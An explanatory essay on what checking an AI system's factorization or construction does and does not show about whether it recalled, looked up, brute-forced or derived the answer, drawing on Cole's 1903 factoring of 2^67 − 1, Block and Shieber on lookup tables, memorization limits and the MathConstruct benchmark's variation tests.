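# What a verified construction or factorization does not show: recall, lookup and brute force

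## What checking a construction or factorization establishes

Many problems in mathematics and computer science ask for an object with a stated property: a divisor of a large number, a graph that avoids some pattern, a counterexample to a conjecture. Checking a proposed answer usually takes far less work than finding one. People who test AI systems like such problems because a short program can mark the answers, even when nobody knew an answer beforehand. But a correct answer alone does not show how the system got it. The system may have worked the object out, memorized it, found it on a web page, or run through millions of candidates until one passed.

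In complexity theory, a *witness* is a concrete object, such as a factor, a graph or a matrix, whose validity anyone can check directly. Another example is the polynomial map that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing conjecture in algebra. A *verifier* is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed witness, and the *generator–verifier gap* is the difference in difficulty between finding a witness and checking it. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) built HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems, around this gap. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* calls the gap asymmetry of verification and argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it.

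In the 1870s, long before AI, William Stanley Jevons remarked that multiplying is easy and undoing a multiplication is hard. He thought nobody else was ever likely to know the two factors of 8,616,460,799, a prediction that the lecture slides *Factoring Is Probably Not NPC* record as wrong. How much harder it is to factor a number than to multiply its factors therefore depends on the methods available at the time. It also depends on what the person already knows. Jevons had presumably multiplied the two factors together himself, so he needed no method for finding them.

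### One number and its check

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 among the prime numbers. It is not prime. On October 31, 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented its factors to the American Mathematical Society:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

The two numbers on the right are the witness. The verifier is multiplication, which anyone can do on paper by splitting the smaller factor into 193,000,000 + 707,000 + 721:

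| Step | Result |
|---|---:|
| 761,838,257,287 × 193,000,000 | 147,034,783,656,391,000,000 |
| 761,838,257,287 × 707,000 | 538,619,647,901,909,000 |
| 761,838,257,287 × 721 | 549,285,383,503,927 |
| Sum | 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 |

In a famous story, Cole checked his factorization of 2^67 − 1 in front of an audience. The historian Leo Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, quotes it from a popular 1951 book by Eric Temple Bell. Cole walks to the board, works out 2^67, subtracts 1, multiplies the two factors by longhand and sits down to applause without having said a word. Corry distrusts the story, partly because Bell is an unreliable source and partly because Cole's printed paper contains much more than these two calculations. Even if the story is true, the audience learned only that the factors were right, and would have needed the paper to learn how Cole found them.

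*MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of competition problems that ask for constructions, defines a construction problem as a statement P, parameters θ that fill in its blanks, and a verification function V_θ from the set of possible objects to {0, 1}. An object o is a solution exactly when V_θ(o) = 1. The function's only input is the object, so if one system remembers o and another derives it, both get the same verdict. A stricter verifier would also return the same verdict for both, because it is still a function of o.

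When a number is the product of two primes, an evaluator cannot tell from the factors how a system found them, because every correct answer is the same apart from the order of the factors. Other problems have many correct answers. For example, one problem in MathConstruct asks for an n × n matrix of rank at most 3, with zeros on the diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. The matrix with entries (i − j)² works, since (i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j² makes it a sum of three matrices of rank 1. So does the matrix with entries (x_i − x_j)² for any distinct real numbers x_1, …, x_n. If a system returned an odd-looking matrix that matched a published one entry for entry, an evaluator might well suspect recall. A match on (i − j)² would be little evidence of recall, because a person working from scratch might also arrive at it.

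### Four routes to the same factors

The *route* is the way a system obtained its witness. For Cole's number every route is open.

*Recall* means reproducing an object, or a recipe for it, from the training data. Bell's book prints both factors, and so does the ProofWiki entry *147,573,952,589,676,412,927*, which cites David Wells's popular book *Curious and Interesting Numbers*. Together the factors have 21 digits, only a few more than a credit card number.

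*Lookup* means fetching the object or its recipe during the run, from the web, a file or a database. *Table of Prime Factors of the Mersenne Numbers* (Molteno and Ward, 2009) gives both factors of 2^67 − 1 in the row for exponent 67. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the smaller factor in *Smallest prime factor of Mersenne numbers*, and dividing 2^67 − 1 by it gives the other. Recall and lookup both depend on *contamination*, the presence of a problem, its answer or a close equivalent in the training data or in material the system can reach during the run. A lookup will normally appear in the *run record*, the log of what a system wrote, executed and fetched while it produced an answer, but recall may not.

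*Enumeration*, or brute force, means generating many candidates, usually by program, and keeping one that passes the check. Dividing 2^67 − 1 by 3, 5, 7 and so on through the odd numbers would reach its smaller factor, 193,707,721, after about 97 million divisions. Far fewer are needed, because every prime factor p of 2^67 − 1 has the form 134k + 1. Dividing 2^67 by p leaves remainder 1, and because 67 is prime, no smaller positive power of 2 does the same. By Fermat's little theorem, 2^(p−1) also leaves remainder 1, so 67 divides p − 1. Since p is odd, p − 1 is also even, which makes it a multiple of 134. The smaller factor is the case k = 1,445,580, so at most 1,445,580 trial divisions reach it, which a laptop can easily do. Caldwell's *Modular restrictions on Mersenne divisors* proves this condition and a further one, due to Euler, that p must leave remainder 1 or 7 on division by 8, which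 halves the number of candidates to 722,790.

*Derivation* means working out the object from the structure of the problem, and it is usually what an evaluator hopes to measure. Cole's *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903) comes as close to derivation as anyone is likely to for 2^67 − 1, but it describes a mixture of methods. Cole started from known results. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas had announced that the number was composite, and the theorems on the form of its factors were standard. Cole then turned to enumeration, narrowing the candidates further to the forms 1608k + 1 and 1608l + 1207 and sifting the first sixteen million natural numbers without finding a factor. The smaller factor is about twelve times that limit.

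Then Cole changed the problem. If u and v are the factors, their product is a difference of two squares:

uv = [(u + v)/2]² − [(u − v)/2]²

It is therefore enough to find (u + v)/2. Cole had compiled a table of quadratic remainders of 2^67 − 1, the remainders that square numbers leave on division by it, and used it to work out which remainders (u + v)/2 could leave on division by 67², 8, 5, 7, 13 and 81. Together these possibilities form 48 arithmetic progressions, each with a step of 1,323,536,760, which reduced a hopeless search to a short one. The progression that succeeded was 1,323,536,760x + 1,160,932,384. Sifting the values of x with five more primes left x = 287, which makes (u + v)/2 equal to 381,015,982,504. The square of that number exceeds 2^67 − 1 by exactly the square of 380,822,274,783, and the sum and difference of these two numbers are the factors.

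A system today can factor 2^67 − 1 just by calling a general factoring routine. The OEIS page that lists the smaller factor also prints a one-line program that calls such a routine, so a system could use the page either to look up the factor or to compute it. Montgomery's *A Survey of Modern Integer Factorization Algorithms* reviews the methods behind these routines. The draft essay *How Cole factored 2^67* explains that the fastest methods look for squares that leave convenient remainders when divided by the number being factored. For example, when divided by 1649, 41² leaves remainder 32 and 43² leaves remainder 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6400 = 80². The product 41 × 43 leaves remainder 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. The greatest common divisor of 114 − 80 = 34 and 1649 is therefore a candidate factor, and it equals 17, which divides 1649.

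It is not obvious which of the four routes a call to such a routine belongs to. The algorithm exploits the structure of the problem, but the system supplied only the knowledge that the command exists, which is recall of a recipe. An evaluator who counts the result as derivation credits the model with the work of the library's programmers. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, with trial division by numbers of the form 134k + 1. A system that remembers the theorem and writes the loop has combined recall with enumeration. If it proves the theorem first, it has also done some derivation, but the factors are the same in both cases.

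### Why ruling out a lucky guess is not enough

A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time. Cole's number has only one nine-digit divisor, so a random nine-digit guess would be right one time in 900 million. Knowing that the divisor has the form 134k + 1 would improve the odds only to about one in 6.7 million. For this reason, Balunović and colleagues chose problems with large spaces of possible answers and generally avoided those whose answer is a single integer.

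Long odds against guessing an answer do not show that the system reasoned its way to it, because those odds apply only to a process that picks once and without information. A system that recalls or looks up the factors has all the information it needs, however large the answer space is. An object too long to store would prevent this, as would a *fresh instance*, one generated after training and unpredictable beforehand. A system that enumerates candidates makes 1,445,580 guesses and checks each one. Here the generator–verifier gap works against the evaluator, since the easier an answer is to check, the less computation it takes to reject a million failures. Balunović and colleagues evidently saw that large answer spaces would not rule out these other routes, because they took separate steps against them. They set each problem with several different parameters to expose memorization, and they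 ran a code-writing agent to flag problems that can be solved by brute force.

### Valid, new, and able

People who announce a construction or factorization tend to claim that the object is valid, that it is new, and that the system can solve problems of this kind. Verification is direct evidence only of validity.

Checking a factorization proves that it is valid, but some verifiers provide weaker evidence. HorizonMath accepts a proposed formula for a constant if it agrees with a numerical reference value to as many as 20 decimal digits. Wang and colleagues call accepted formulas high-confidence conjectures until someone proves them.

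Novelty depends on what other people already knew. Cole's factors were new in October 1903, although Lucas had announced earlier that the number was composite. The same factors are still valid today but are no longer new. Multiplying them gives the same result now as it did then, so anyone who claims novelty has to search the literature.

A correct construction or factorization can be worthless as evidence that the method behind it would solve other problems. *Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer* (Smolin, Smith and Vargo, 2013) demonstrates this with a penny. To factor a number N, Shor's algorithm, the best-known quantum factoring method, takes a base a and finds the period with which the remainders of its powers on division by N repeat. Experimenters had been simplifying their circuits by picking bases with short periods. Smolin and colleagues showed that anyone who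 already knows the two prime factors can compute a base with period 2, which shrinks the quantum circuit until its output is a random bit that a coin toss could supply instead. They tossed a 1968 penny twenty times and "factored" RSA-768, a 768-bit number. The factors in their paper are correct, even though a penny cannot factor anything. They concluded that such experiments should be judged by the length of the period found, not the size of the number.

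Someone who doesn't already know a number's factors can still find them easily if they are close together. In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) examined ten 2048-bit numbers from a claimed quantum factorization, each the product of two primes that differ by only 2 or 6. Each number is therefore exactly 1 or 9 less than a perfect square, so one can find its factors by taking a square root and applying Cole's difference of squares. Their program for the VIC-20, a home computer from 1981, factored all ten in roughly 16.5 seconds each. It would fail on Cole's far smaller number because the factors are more than 761 billion apart.

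Wang and colleagues lean toward treating novelty as a sign of ability. Because the solutions to their open problems are unknown, they write, a correct one "would therefore signal genuine reasoning ability and autonomous discovery". They are partly right, because a system cannot recall or look up an object that nobody has found, but it can still enumerate candidates or apply a method it remembers from a similar problem. To rule out enumeration, Wang and colleagues try to exclude problems that naive search or standard algorithms would solve, so their inference depends on how well they chose the problems as well as on the problems being open. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) are more cautious in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They argue that open problems prevent success by memorizing an exact result, but that even a famous one may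 be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Conversely, a system that derived Cole's factors from scratch would have shown real ability without producing anything new.

Evidence of ability has to come from further instances, such as *variations*, which are the same problem with different parameters. A stricter score, *robust accuracy*, is the share of problems for which a model solves every variation tested. But lookup or brute force can solve some variations too. For example, changing the exponent in 2^67 − 1 to the next prime gives 2^71 − 1, whose smallest prime factor is 228,479. That factor is the next entry in the same OEIS table, and a program that tries numbers of the form 142k + 1 finds it after 1,609 divisions.

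## What theory says about inferring the route from the answer

The smallest prime factor of 2^71 − 1 can be looked up in a table. No table could list the factors of every large number, so a system that keeps factoring large numbers chosen at random must be doing something other than looking up stored answers. This inference is sound given premises about how much the system can store and how the evaluator chose the numbers, but it rules out only stored answers and leaves many other methods possible. Much of the reasoning comes from an old dispute about whether a machine could pass for intelligent by memorizing conversations.

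### Block's table and Shieber's reply

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that would pass without thinking. Its programmers write down every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this after each new sentence from the judge, matching the whole conversation so far. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any wit in its replies is the programmers' own. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

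Block knew the table would be absurdly large. He started from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and calculated that an hour's conversation of a hundred sentences could be any of 10^1500 strings. The size did not matter to his argument, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. An evaluator, however, is testing a system that actually exists and runs on a finite number of chips.

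In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber granted Block's logical point and asked what it would take to exclude the table in practice. If someone throws a hundred darts at random at a black board with one red region, and 75 land in the red, the region probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, if a judge draws k questions at random from all possible questions, and the machine answers at least three-quarters of them sensibly, the probability that it could handle less than half of all possible questions is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

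The rest of the argument is about storage. The space needed to store answers to the questions the judge asks grows in proportion to their number, but the space needed for answers to half of all possible questions grows exponentially with the length of a question. Shieber assumed, generously, that the universe could hold 10^200 bits. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is roughly 670, and English carries about one bit of information per character, so a table covering every exchange of 670 characters would not fit in the universe. An exchange of that length is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, exchanges of about 800 words would be long enough to exceed its capacity.

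This defeats Block's argument, Shieber wrote, but does not show that the Turing test is a sufficient test of intelligence, since some other argument against the test might succeed. It also depends on the judge asking questions that the machine's makers could not predict. A judge who keeps to topics the makers prepared for will get an equally impressive transcript, which Shieber calls a "cooked demo". A transcript therefore proves little to anyone who did not choose the questions. Published factorizations have the same weakness, though it is easier to miss. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but only someone who knows how the numbers were chosen can infer anything about how the factors were found.

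### How many factorizations a model could hold

A language model has a far lower storage limit than the universe. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated this limit by training small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have memorized something about them. The researchers measured memorization as the number of bits in the strings minus the number needed to write them down with the trained model's help. As they enlarged the dataset, this total rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

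At that rate a model with a trillion parameters holds 3.6 × 10^12 bits. That is room for 3.6 × 10^10 factors of 100 bits each, provided that the model stores nothing else, not even English. Suppose an evaluator now picks two 100-bit primes at random and multiplies them. There are about 9.2 × 10^27 primes of that length, so the number of possible products is about

(9.2 × 10^27)² / 2 ≈ 4 × 10^55

The chance that the model has stored the answer for this product is about 1 in 10^45. The model could use the same memory more effectively by storing primes and dividing the number by each of them, which mixes recall with enumeration. Either of the product's two prime factors could be among those stored, and the chance of success rises to about 1 in 10^17, which is still far too low for recall to explain the answer.

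The figure of 3.6 bits is less certain than this arithmetic suggests. Morris and colleagues measured it on models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, so applying it to a trillion is a long extrapolation. They also call it a lower bound, because training may not find the best use of the available space. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower value, about 0.78 bits per parameter, for models that memorized random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), think the usual estimates are too low. They trained small transformers on up to 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and found that the number of facts a model could memorize grew exponentially with the network's width. They attribute the lower estimates to short training and poorly tuned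 settings.

None of this makes recall more plausible, because a model cannot store more information than its parameters contain. Morris and colleagues state this limit formally. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters contain 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even if every bit were used to store factors, the model could hold only 1.6 × 10^11 of them, and the odds would hardly change. The same limit applies to the result of Basareh and colleagues. Their models also contain a table of vectors for the names in the facts. This table grows with the dataset, and the researchers count it separately from the rest of the network.

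For a famous number, the calculation does not rule out recall. Cole's smaller factor of 2^67 − 1 has 28 bits, which eight parameters could store at 3.6 bits each. The factor may not need to appear on many web pages for a model to memorize it. According to *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), large transformers can memorize a random binary sequence after seeing it once.

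The argument also fails for new numbers if they are too small. There are 38,635 primes of 20 bits and about 750 million products of two of them. A complete table of the smaller factors would take 1.5 × 10^10 bits, which fits in a model with roughly four billion parameters. Such a model could therefore have stored the factors of a number before an evaluator generated it. Shieber's logarithm gives a rough threshold. Since 3.6 × 10^10 is about 2^35, the trillion-parameter model could in principle hold a 100-bit answer for every case of a problem with 35 unpredictable bits or fewer. The products of two 100-bit primes have about 185 unpredictable bits, while a competition problem in which the evaluator changes one small parameter may have five or six.

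### Searching instead of remembering

A system that factors random 200-bit numbers is therefore computing the factors or getting something else to compute them. That need not be impressive, because ordinary software can factor a 200-bit number, which has about 60 decimal digits. In *Distributed Quadratic Sieve running time*, a note posted on GitHub, martani (2012) gives a time of 16.76 minutes for a 199-bit number, down from about 17 hours before the work was distributed. More recently, Stamm-Wilbrandt factored a 116-digit number in under 29 minutes on a six-core desktop computer. Morris and colleagues distinguish memorization from generalization. A model that prints all 31 digits of 2^100 need not have stored them, because it may be able to do the arithmetic. Storage limits rule out long lists of answers but not a short method for producing them, and a factoring method takes up very little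 room.

To judge whether a search could have found an object, an evaluator needs to know how many candidates the system could test and how likely each was to pass. Suppose each candidate independently passes the check with probability p. All B candidates fail with probability (1 − p)^B, so the search succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^B

While B is much smaller than 1/p, this is close to B × p. By the time B reaches 3/p it is about 95 percent. The difficulty is in choosing p, which depends on where the candidates come from as well as on the problem. For example, a program might look for Cole's smaller factor by drawing ten million random candidates:

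| Candidates drawn from | p | Chance of success |
|---|---:|---:|
| All nine-digit numbers | 1 in 900 million | 1.1% |
| Nine-digit numbers of the form 134k + 1 | 1 in 6.7 million | 77% |
| The same, with remainder 1 or 7 on division by 8 | 1 in 3.4 million | 95% |

The number, the check and the computing budget are the same in every row, but using two standard facts about the divisors of Mersenne numbers raises the chance of success from very low to nearly certain. The formula assumes the candidates are independent. A program that never repeats a candidate has a somewhat better chance than the formula gives, and one that learns from near misses may do much better.

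At a billion divisions per second, trying every 100-bit prime on a 200-bit product would take about 3 × 10^11 years. The quadratic sieve in martani's test is also a search, but it looks for squares with convenient remainders and finishes in minutes. Better methods and machines also make old estimates obsolete. A 93-digit number that took 13 days to factor in a 1990 paper took about 70 minutes on a desktop computer in a test described on the blog brainwagon. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so an evaluator who calls a search infeasible can only mean that no known method would have succeeded on the hardware available, and that judgment may be wrong a few years later.

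### Fresh challenges, replay and precomputation

Cryptographers face a closely related problem, because someone could record a valid reply to an identity check and send it again later. They guard against this with fresh challenges. In an example from the Open University's *Network security* course, Alice generates a random number, encrypts it and sends it to Bob, who decrypts it and attaches it to his message. Alice then checks that it is the number she just issued. A recording fails the check because it contains an earlier number. METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security* adds that the challenges must come from a space so large that none of them repeats, a condition that 20-bit primes do not meet.

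A fresh factoring problem likewise rules out stored answers, since any answer stored before the test belongs to a different number. But a system can still pass the problem on to someone else. Block describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks like a genius because he copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. Jones needs no understanding of chess, even if every position is new and a table of old games would not help. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by relaying each judge's messages to the other. An AI system that sends a fresh number to an online factoring service and returns the result does much the same thing.

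Stored answers and fresh computation can also be combined. Martin Hellman's *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (1980) shows how to do this to break a cipher with N possible keys. Exhaustive search needs almost no memory but takes up to N steps to find each key. A full table needs N entries, but once it is built, finding each key takes about one step. Hellman's compromise uses a function f that encrypts a fixed message with a given key and shortens the result so it can serve as another key. The attacker starts from a random key, applies f t times and stores only the first and last values of the resulting chain, then repeats the process to build m chains.

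Later the attacker intercepts the fixed message encrypted with an unknown key and shortens it, which gives f of that key. Applying f repeatedly may then produce the stored end of one of the chains. If it does, the attacker recomputes that chain from its start, and the key is the value just before the shortened message. Two stored values therefore cover a chain of t keys. Exhaustive search with t steps succeeds with probability t/N, and a table with m entries succeeds with probability m/N. The combination succeeds with probability about mt/N, as long as the chains do not overlap much. By building many tables with slightly different versions of f, the attacker can find most keys with about N^(2/3) entries in total and N^(2/3) steps per key.

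The method first requires about N steps of preparation. For the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher with 56-bit keys, Hellman estimated that this would take a year on a machine costing about $4 million. Each key would then cost about $10 to find, compared with $5,000 by exhaustive search. Amirazizi and Hellman (1988), in *Time-Memory-Processor Trade-offs*, later showed that the usual trade-offs have no asymptotic advantage over exhaustive search, but this does not rule out an advantage at a particular problem size. A fast answer to a new problem may therefore depend on a year of earlier work that the evaluator does not see.

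An evaluator can defend against such tables by changing what their builder had to fix in advance. Hellman's tables, for example, work for one chosen message and are useless against encryptions of another. A large enough problem space also protects against them. For products of two 100-bit primes, Hellman's time-memory trade-off would need about 10^37 entries and some 4 × 10^55 steps of preparation, so relying on stored answers would still be impractical.

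### Having an object and having found it

Lucas knew that 2^67 − 1 was composite but, unlike Cole, could not name its factors. Cryptographers formalize this difference with proofs of knowledge, in which a prover convinces a verifier that it has a witness, such as a number's factors, possibly without revealing it. Under the definition in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992), convincing the verifier demonstrates knowledge if a procedure called a knowledge extractor could compute the witness by querying the prover. The extractor's average running time may increase in inverse proportion to how often the prover convinces the verifier.

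When a system prints the factors of a number, the extractor only has to read them. The definition matters more when the system keeps them secret, for instance because a company wants to show it can factor a number without publishing the result. In either case, the definition does not restrict how the system got the factors, so someone who copied them from Cole's desk would know them, in this sense, as well as Cole does. Bellare and Goldreich deliberately make no assumptions about how the prover works, and do not even require that a computer could produce its messages.

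Evaluators usually care about ability, a stronger notion than possession. Shieber notes that Bellare and Goldreich also worked on proofs of ability, in which passing the verifier's test amounts to being able to compute a given function. A system that reliably factors fresh 200-bit numbers has that ability, and so does a laptop with the right software.

### A calculation over the four routes

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a correct answer should change their view of which route produced it. The evaluator gives each route a probability before the test, multiplies it by the probability that a system using that route would succeed, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent. All the inputs below are illustrative. Each route starts at 25 percent, which is unrealistic but makes it easy to see which routes the evidence favors. Running a factoring program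 or calling a factoring service counts as enumeration.

Suppose that recall, lookup and enumeration would each factor Cole's number with probability 0.95, and derivation with probability 0.80. Suppose also that enumeration and derivation have the same success rates on each of ten fresh products of two 100-bit primes. Enumeration then factors all ten with probability 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, and derivation with probability 0.80^10 ≈ 0.11. Recall and lookup can succeed only if the test numbers leaked together with their factors. The assumed chance of such a leak is 1 in 1,000, and a leak is assumed to give the system all ten answers.

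| Route | Before | Chance of solving Cole's number | After solving it | Chance of solving ten fresh numbers | After solving all ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 25% | 0.95 | 26% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Lookup | 25% | 0.95 | 26% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Enumeration | 25% | 0.95 | 26% | 0.60 | 85% |
| Derivation | 25% | 0.80 | 22% | 0.11 | 15% |

Solving Cole's number barely changes the probabilities and, if anything, counts slightly against derivation, because the other routes are more reliable. Solving ten fresh numbers almost rules out recall and lookup, whose combined probability drops from 50 percent to 0.3 percent. Enumeration gains all of that lost probability and some of derivation's, because a factoring program would be expected to get a perfect score. If derivation were as reliable as enumeration, each would end at about 50 percent, and the test would not have changed the ratio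 between them.

Success on the fresh numbers is evidence about how the system handled those numbers, but it doesn't show how the system got Cole's factors. The same system may well have run a program for all ten fresh numbers and recited Cole's factors from memory.

If one leak would expose every answer, a longer test does not reduce the probability of recall or lookup, and each stays about as probable as the evaluator considers a leak to be. A model could store ten 100-bit factors in about 280 parameters. If the evaluator put the chance of a leak at 5 percent, the final probabilities of recall and lookup would each be about 6 percent.

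More correct answers would not make derivation more probable either. With the original numbers, a second set of ten would lower its probability from 15 percent to about 3 percent. To raise it, the evaluator needs evidence that is more likely under derivation than under enumeration. If the run record contained something a hundred times more likely under derivation, the probability would rise from 15 percent to about 95 percent.

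## Experiments that change the parameters of construction problems

An evaluator can generate as many new factoring problems as they need. Good olympiad problems are much scarcer, but many contain a number that the evaluator can change. A system that has memorized the answer for one value should fail on the others. Balunović and colleagues designed MathConstruct around this test.

They read about 3,500 problems from the archives of 20 competitions and chose 158 that require constructing an object. They later dropped 37 because of faults they could not fix. For each of the remaining 121, they wrote a verifier, and wherever possible they replaced the numbers in the question with parameters and wrote a generator that picks new values. This produced 455 instances, just under four per problem.

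In 30 of the problems, the original task was to find a maximum or minimum. A contestant has to prove a bound and then construct an object that reaches it. MathConstruct requires only the object, and the published examples state the bound in the question.

### Average and robust accuracy

Balunović and colleagues tested 14 models in early 2025 and reported both robust accuracy and average accuracy. Average accuracy gives partial credit when a model solves only some variations of a problem.

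| Model | Average accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 28.8% | 12.4% |
| o1 | 44.9% | 24.8% |
| o3-mini | 60.5% | 41.3% |

These scores are out of date. In September 2025 the team added GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, reporting an average accuracy of 82.0 percent but no robust score. A Stanford lab that publishes the results of Balunović and colleagues for each problem instance lists GPT-5 at 81.1 percent. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, nevertheless cites MathConstruct as evidence that language models systematically fail at explicit constructions.

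The benchmark itself also changed. In an earlier version of the paper, Balunović and colleagues had 126 problems and put o3-mini at 53.8 percent average and 34.9 percent robust accuracy. They then dropped five problems and corrected the verifiers of five more, and both scores rose by more than six points. Some of the model's earlier failures were therefore probably faults in the benchmark. (The abstract in the conference proceedings, where Balunović and colleagues mention 127 problems and a best score of 41 percent, is older still.)

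In the corrected results, o3-mini solved every variation of 50 problems and about a third of the variations of the other 71. The team contrasts this with people, who can usually solve all variations of a problem once they have solved the original. Partial success suggests that a model often lacked a general method, but ordinary slips also lower robust accuracy. A model that uses the right method and carries it out correctly 95 percent of the time will solve all four variations of a problem only 81 percent of the time.

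*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) makes it possible to separate these effects. It turns problems from three American competition sets into templates with up to five variants each. The answers are numbers and formulas rather than constructed objects, but the scoring is similar. A loose score averages over the variants, and a strict score requires all of them to be right. Under the strict score, six models with 7 billion parameters lost on average 47.9 percent of their original score on one set, 58.8 percent on another and 72.9 percent on the third. Under the loose score, the average losses work out to about 15, 16 and 14 percent, in the same order.

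Most of the headline drop therefore comes from requiring several correct answers in a row, which would lower a score even if the evaluator repeated the same question five times. Yao and colleagues attribute much of the smaller drop in the loose score to contamination. That is plausible for a model such as Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, which fell from 36.9 to 22.7 on the easiest set, although new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

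### One formula for every matrix size

The rank-3 matrix problem, which the entries (i − j)² solve, shows what variations can and cannot reveal. For n = 5 the rows of the solution are

(0, 1, 4, 9, 16)
(1, 0, 1, 4, 9)
(4, 1, 0, 1, 4)
(9, 4, 1, 0, 1)
(16, 9, 4, 1, 0)

The formula gives a matrix of rank at most 3 for every n. When n is at least 3, every valid matrix also has rank at least 3, because its top-left 3 × 3 block has rows of the form (0, a, b), (c, 0, d) and (e, f, 0), and the determinant of that block, ade + bcf, is positive. MathConstruct does not require this argument.

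Someone could derive the formula in a few minutes. The entries have to be zero when i = j and positive otherwise, and the expression has to be a sum of a few products, each of a function of i and a function of j. The square of the difference is an obvious candidate. But the problem comes from a 2012 university competition whose organizers posted the solutions online, and the benchmark's file for the problem links to them. A model could have memorized the formula, which is far shorter than any of the matrices, and it would then pass for every n just as a model that derived the formula would.

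Variations can therefore show that a system has a general recipe, but not where the recipe came from.

A system may not even need a recipe for this problem. Deleting the last rows and columns of a valid matrix leaves a smaller valid matrix, since the rank cannot go up. The benchmark's generator picks n between 6 and 20, so a system that memorized a single 20 × 20 solution could answer every variation by cutting it down. To exclude this, an evaluator would have to ask for matrices larger than any published one.

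Variations better expose a system that remembers particular objects. One MathConstruct problem asks for sequences in which the entry at position j equals the number of times j appears, counting positions from zero. For example, 1, 2, 1, 0 contains one 0, two 1s, one 2 and no 3s. In a case study, Balunović and colleagues found that o1 immediately connected the problem with "self-describing numbers", a familiar topic in recreational mathematics, and listed ten correct sequences from 1210 and 2020 up to 9210000001000. It solved three of the four variations but failed the one with the parameter set to 17, although the same pattern still works there. Continuing the pattern past 9210000001000 requires entries above 9, and the team suspects that o1 failed because typical examples on the internet contain only digits.

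Later benchmarks change more than the size of a problem. In *MathConstraint* (2026), which covers 39 types of combinatorial problem, some instances have no solution, and a model must either produce a witness or correctly report that none exists. A model that applies a remembered construction without checking whether it fits will fail the instances that have no solution. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026), an AI agent builds each task around a special structure from the literature. A system that spots the structure can solve the problem within ten minutes, but the evaluated system is not shown an explanation of it. A random seed determines each instance, so there can be far more instances than anyone could store. But the solution method still comes from the literature, and a model may remember it.

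*MatheMagic* (2025) goes further and changes the rules of arithmetic, so that a model that uses ordinary arithmetic gets most problems wrong. Even larger models such as Qwen 32B reverted to the ordinary rules more often than chance would explain. An evaluator could change the matrix problem similarly by asking for rank at most 2, with positive entries above the diagonal and negative ones below. The remembered squares would then fail, but the entries j − i would work. Success would show that the system can adapt a recipe or find another one, which is more than changing n can show.

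### Failing on large variations

Balunović and colleagues took ten problems on which Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did reasonably well and tested it on 24 variations of each to see how far the parameters could be changed. They deliberately included trivial and impractically large cases, and measured each variation's size by the number of characters in their own solution.

The model solved nearly all the trivial variations, was fairly consistent across the benchmark's usual range of sizes, and did worse as the solutions grew longer. An agent that wrote brute-force programs succeeded only on very small variations, where the problem often becomes trivial. For instance, every 2 × 2 matrix has rank at most 2, so the rank condition in the matrix problem excludes none of them.

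The model may have had a general method even though it did worse on large variations. The team attributes the decline to long answers and operations on large numbers, both of which leave more room for error. An n × n matrix has n² entries. If a model uses the correct formula and writes each entry correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it produces a perfect matrix 96 percent of the time for n = 6, 67 percent for n = 20 and 8 percent for n = 50.

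In this problem, the verifier rejects a matrix with even one wrong entry. The columns of the correct matrix, (i − j)², are all quadratic functions of the row number. A column with one nonzero entry would be a quadratic function with n − 1 zeros, which is impossible when n is 4 or more. Changing any one entry therefore raises the rank to exactly 4.

An evaluator could use the rank given in the verifier's error message. A rank of 4 in a 20 × 20 matrix suggests that the model had a valid construction and miscopied a number, while a rank of 20 suggests that it had none. A simpler way to deal with copying errors is to let the model submit a formula or a short program instead of writing out the object.

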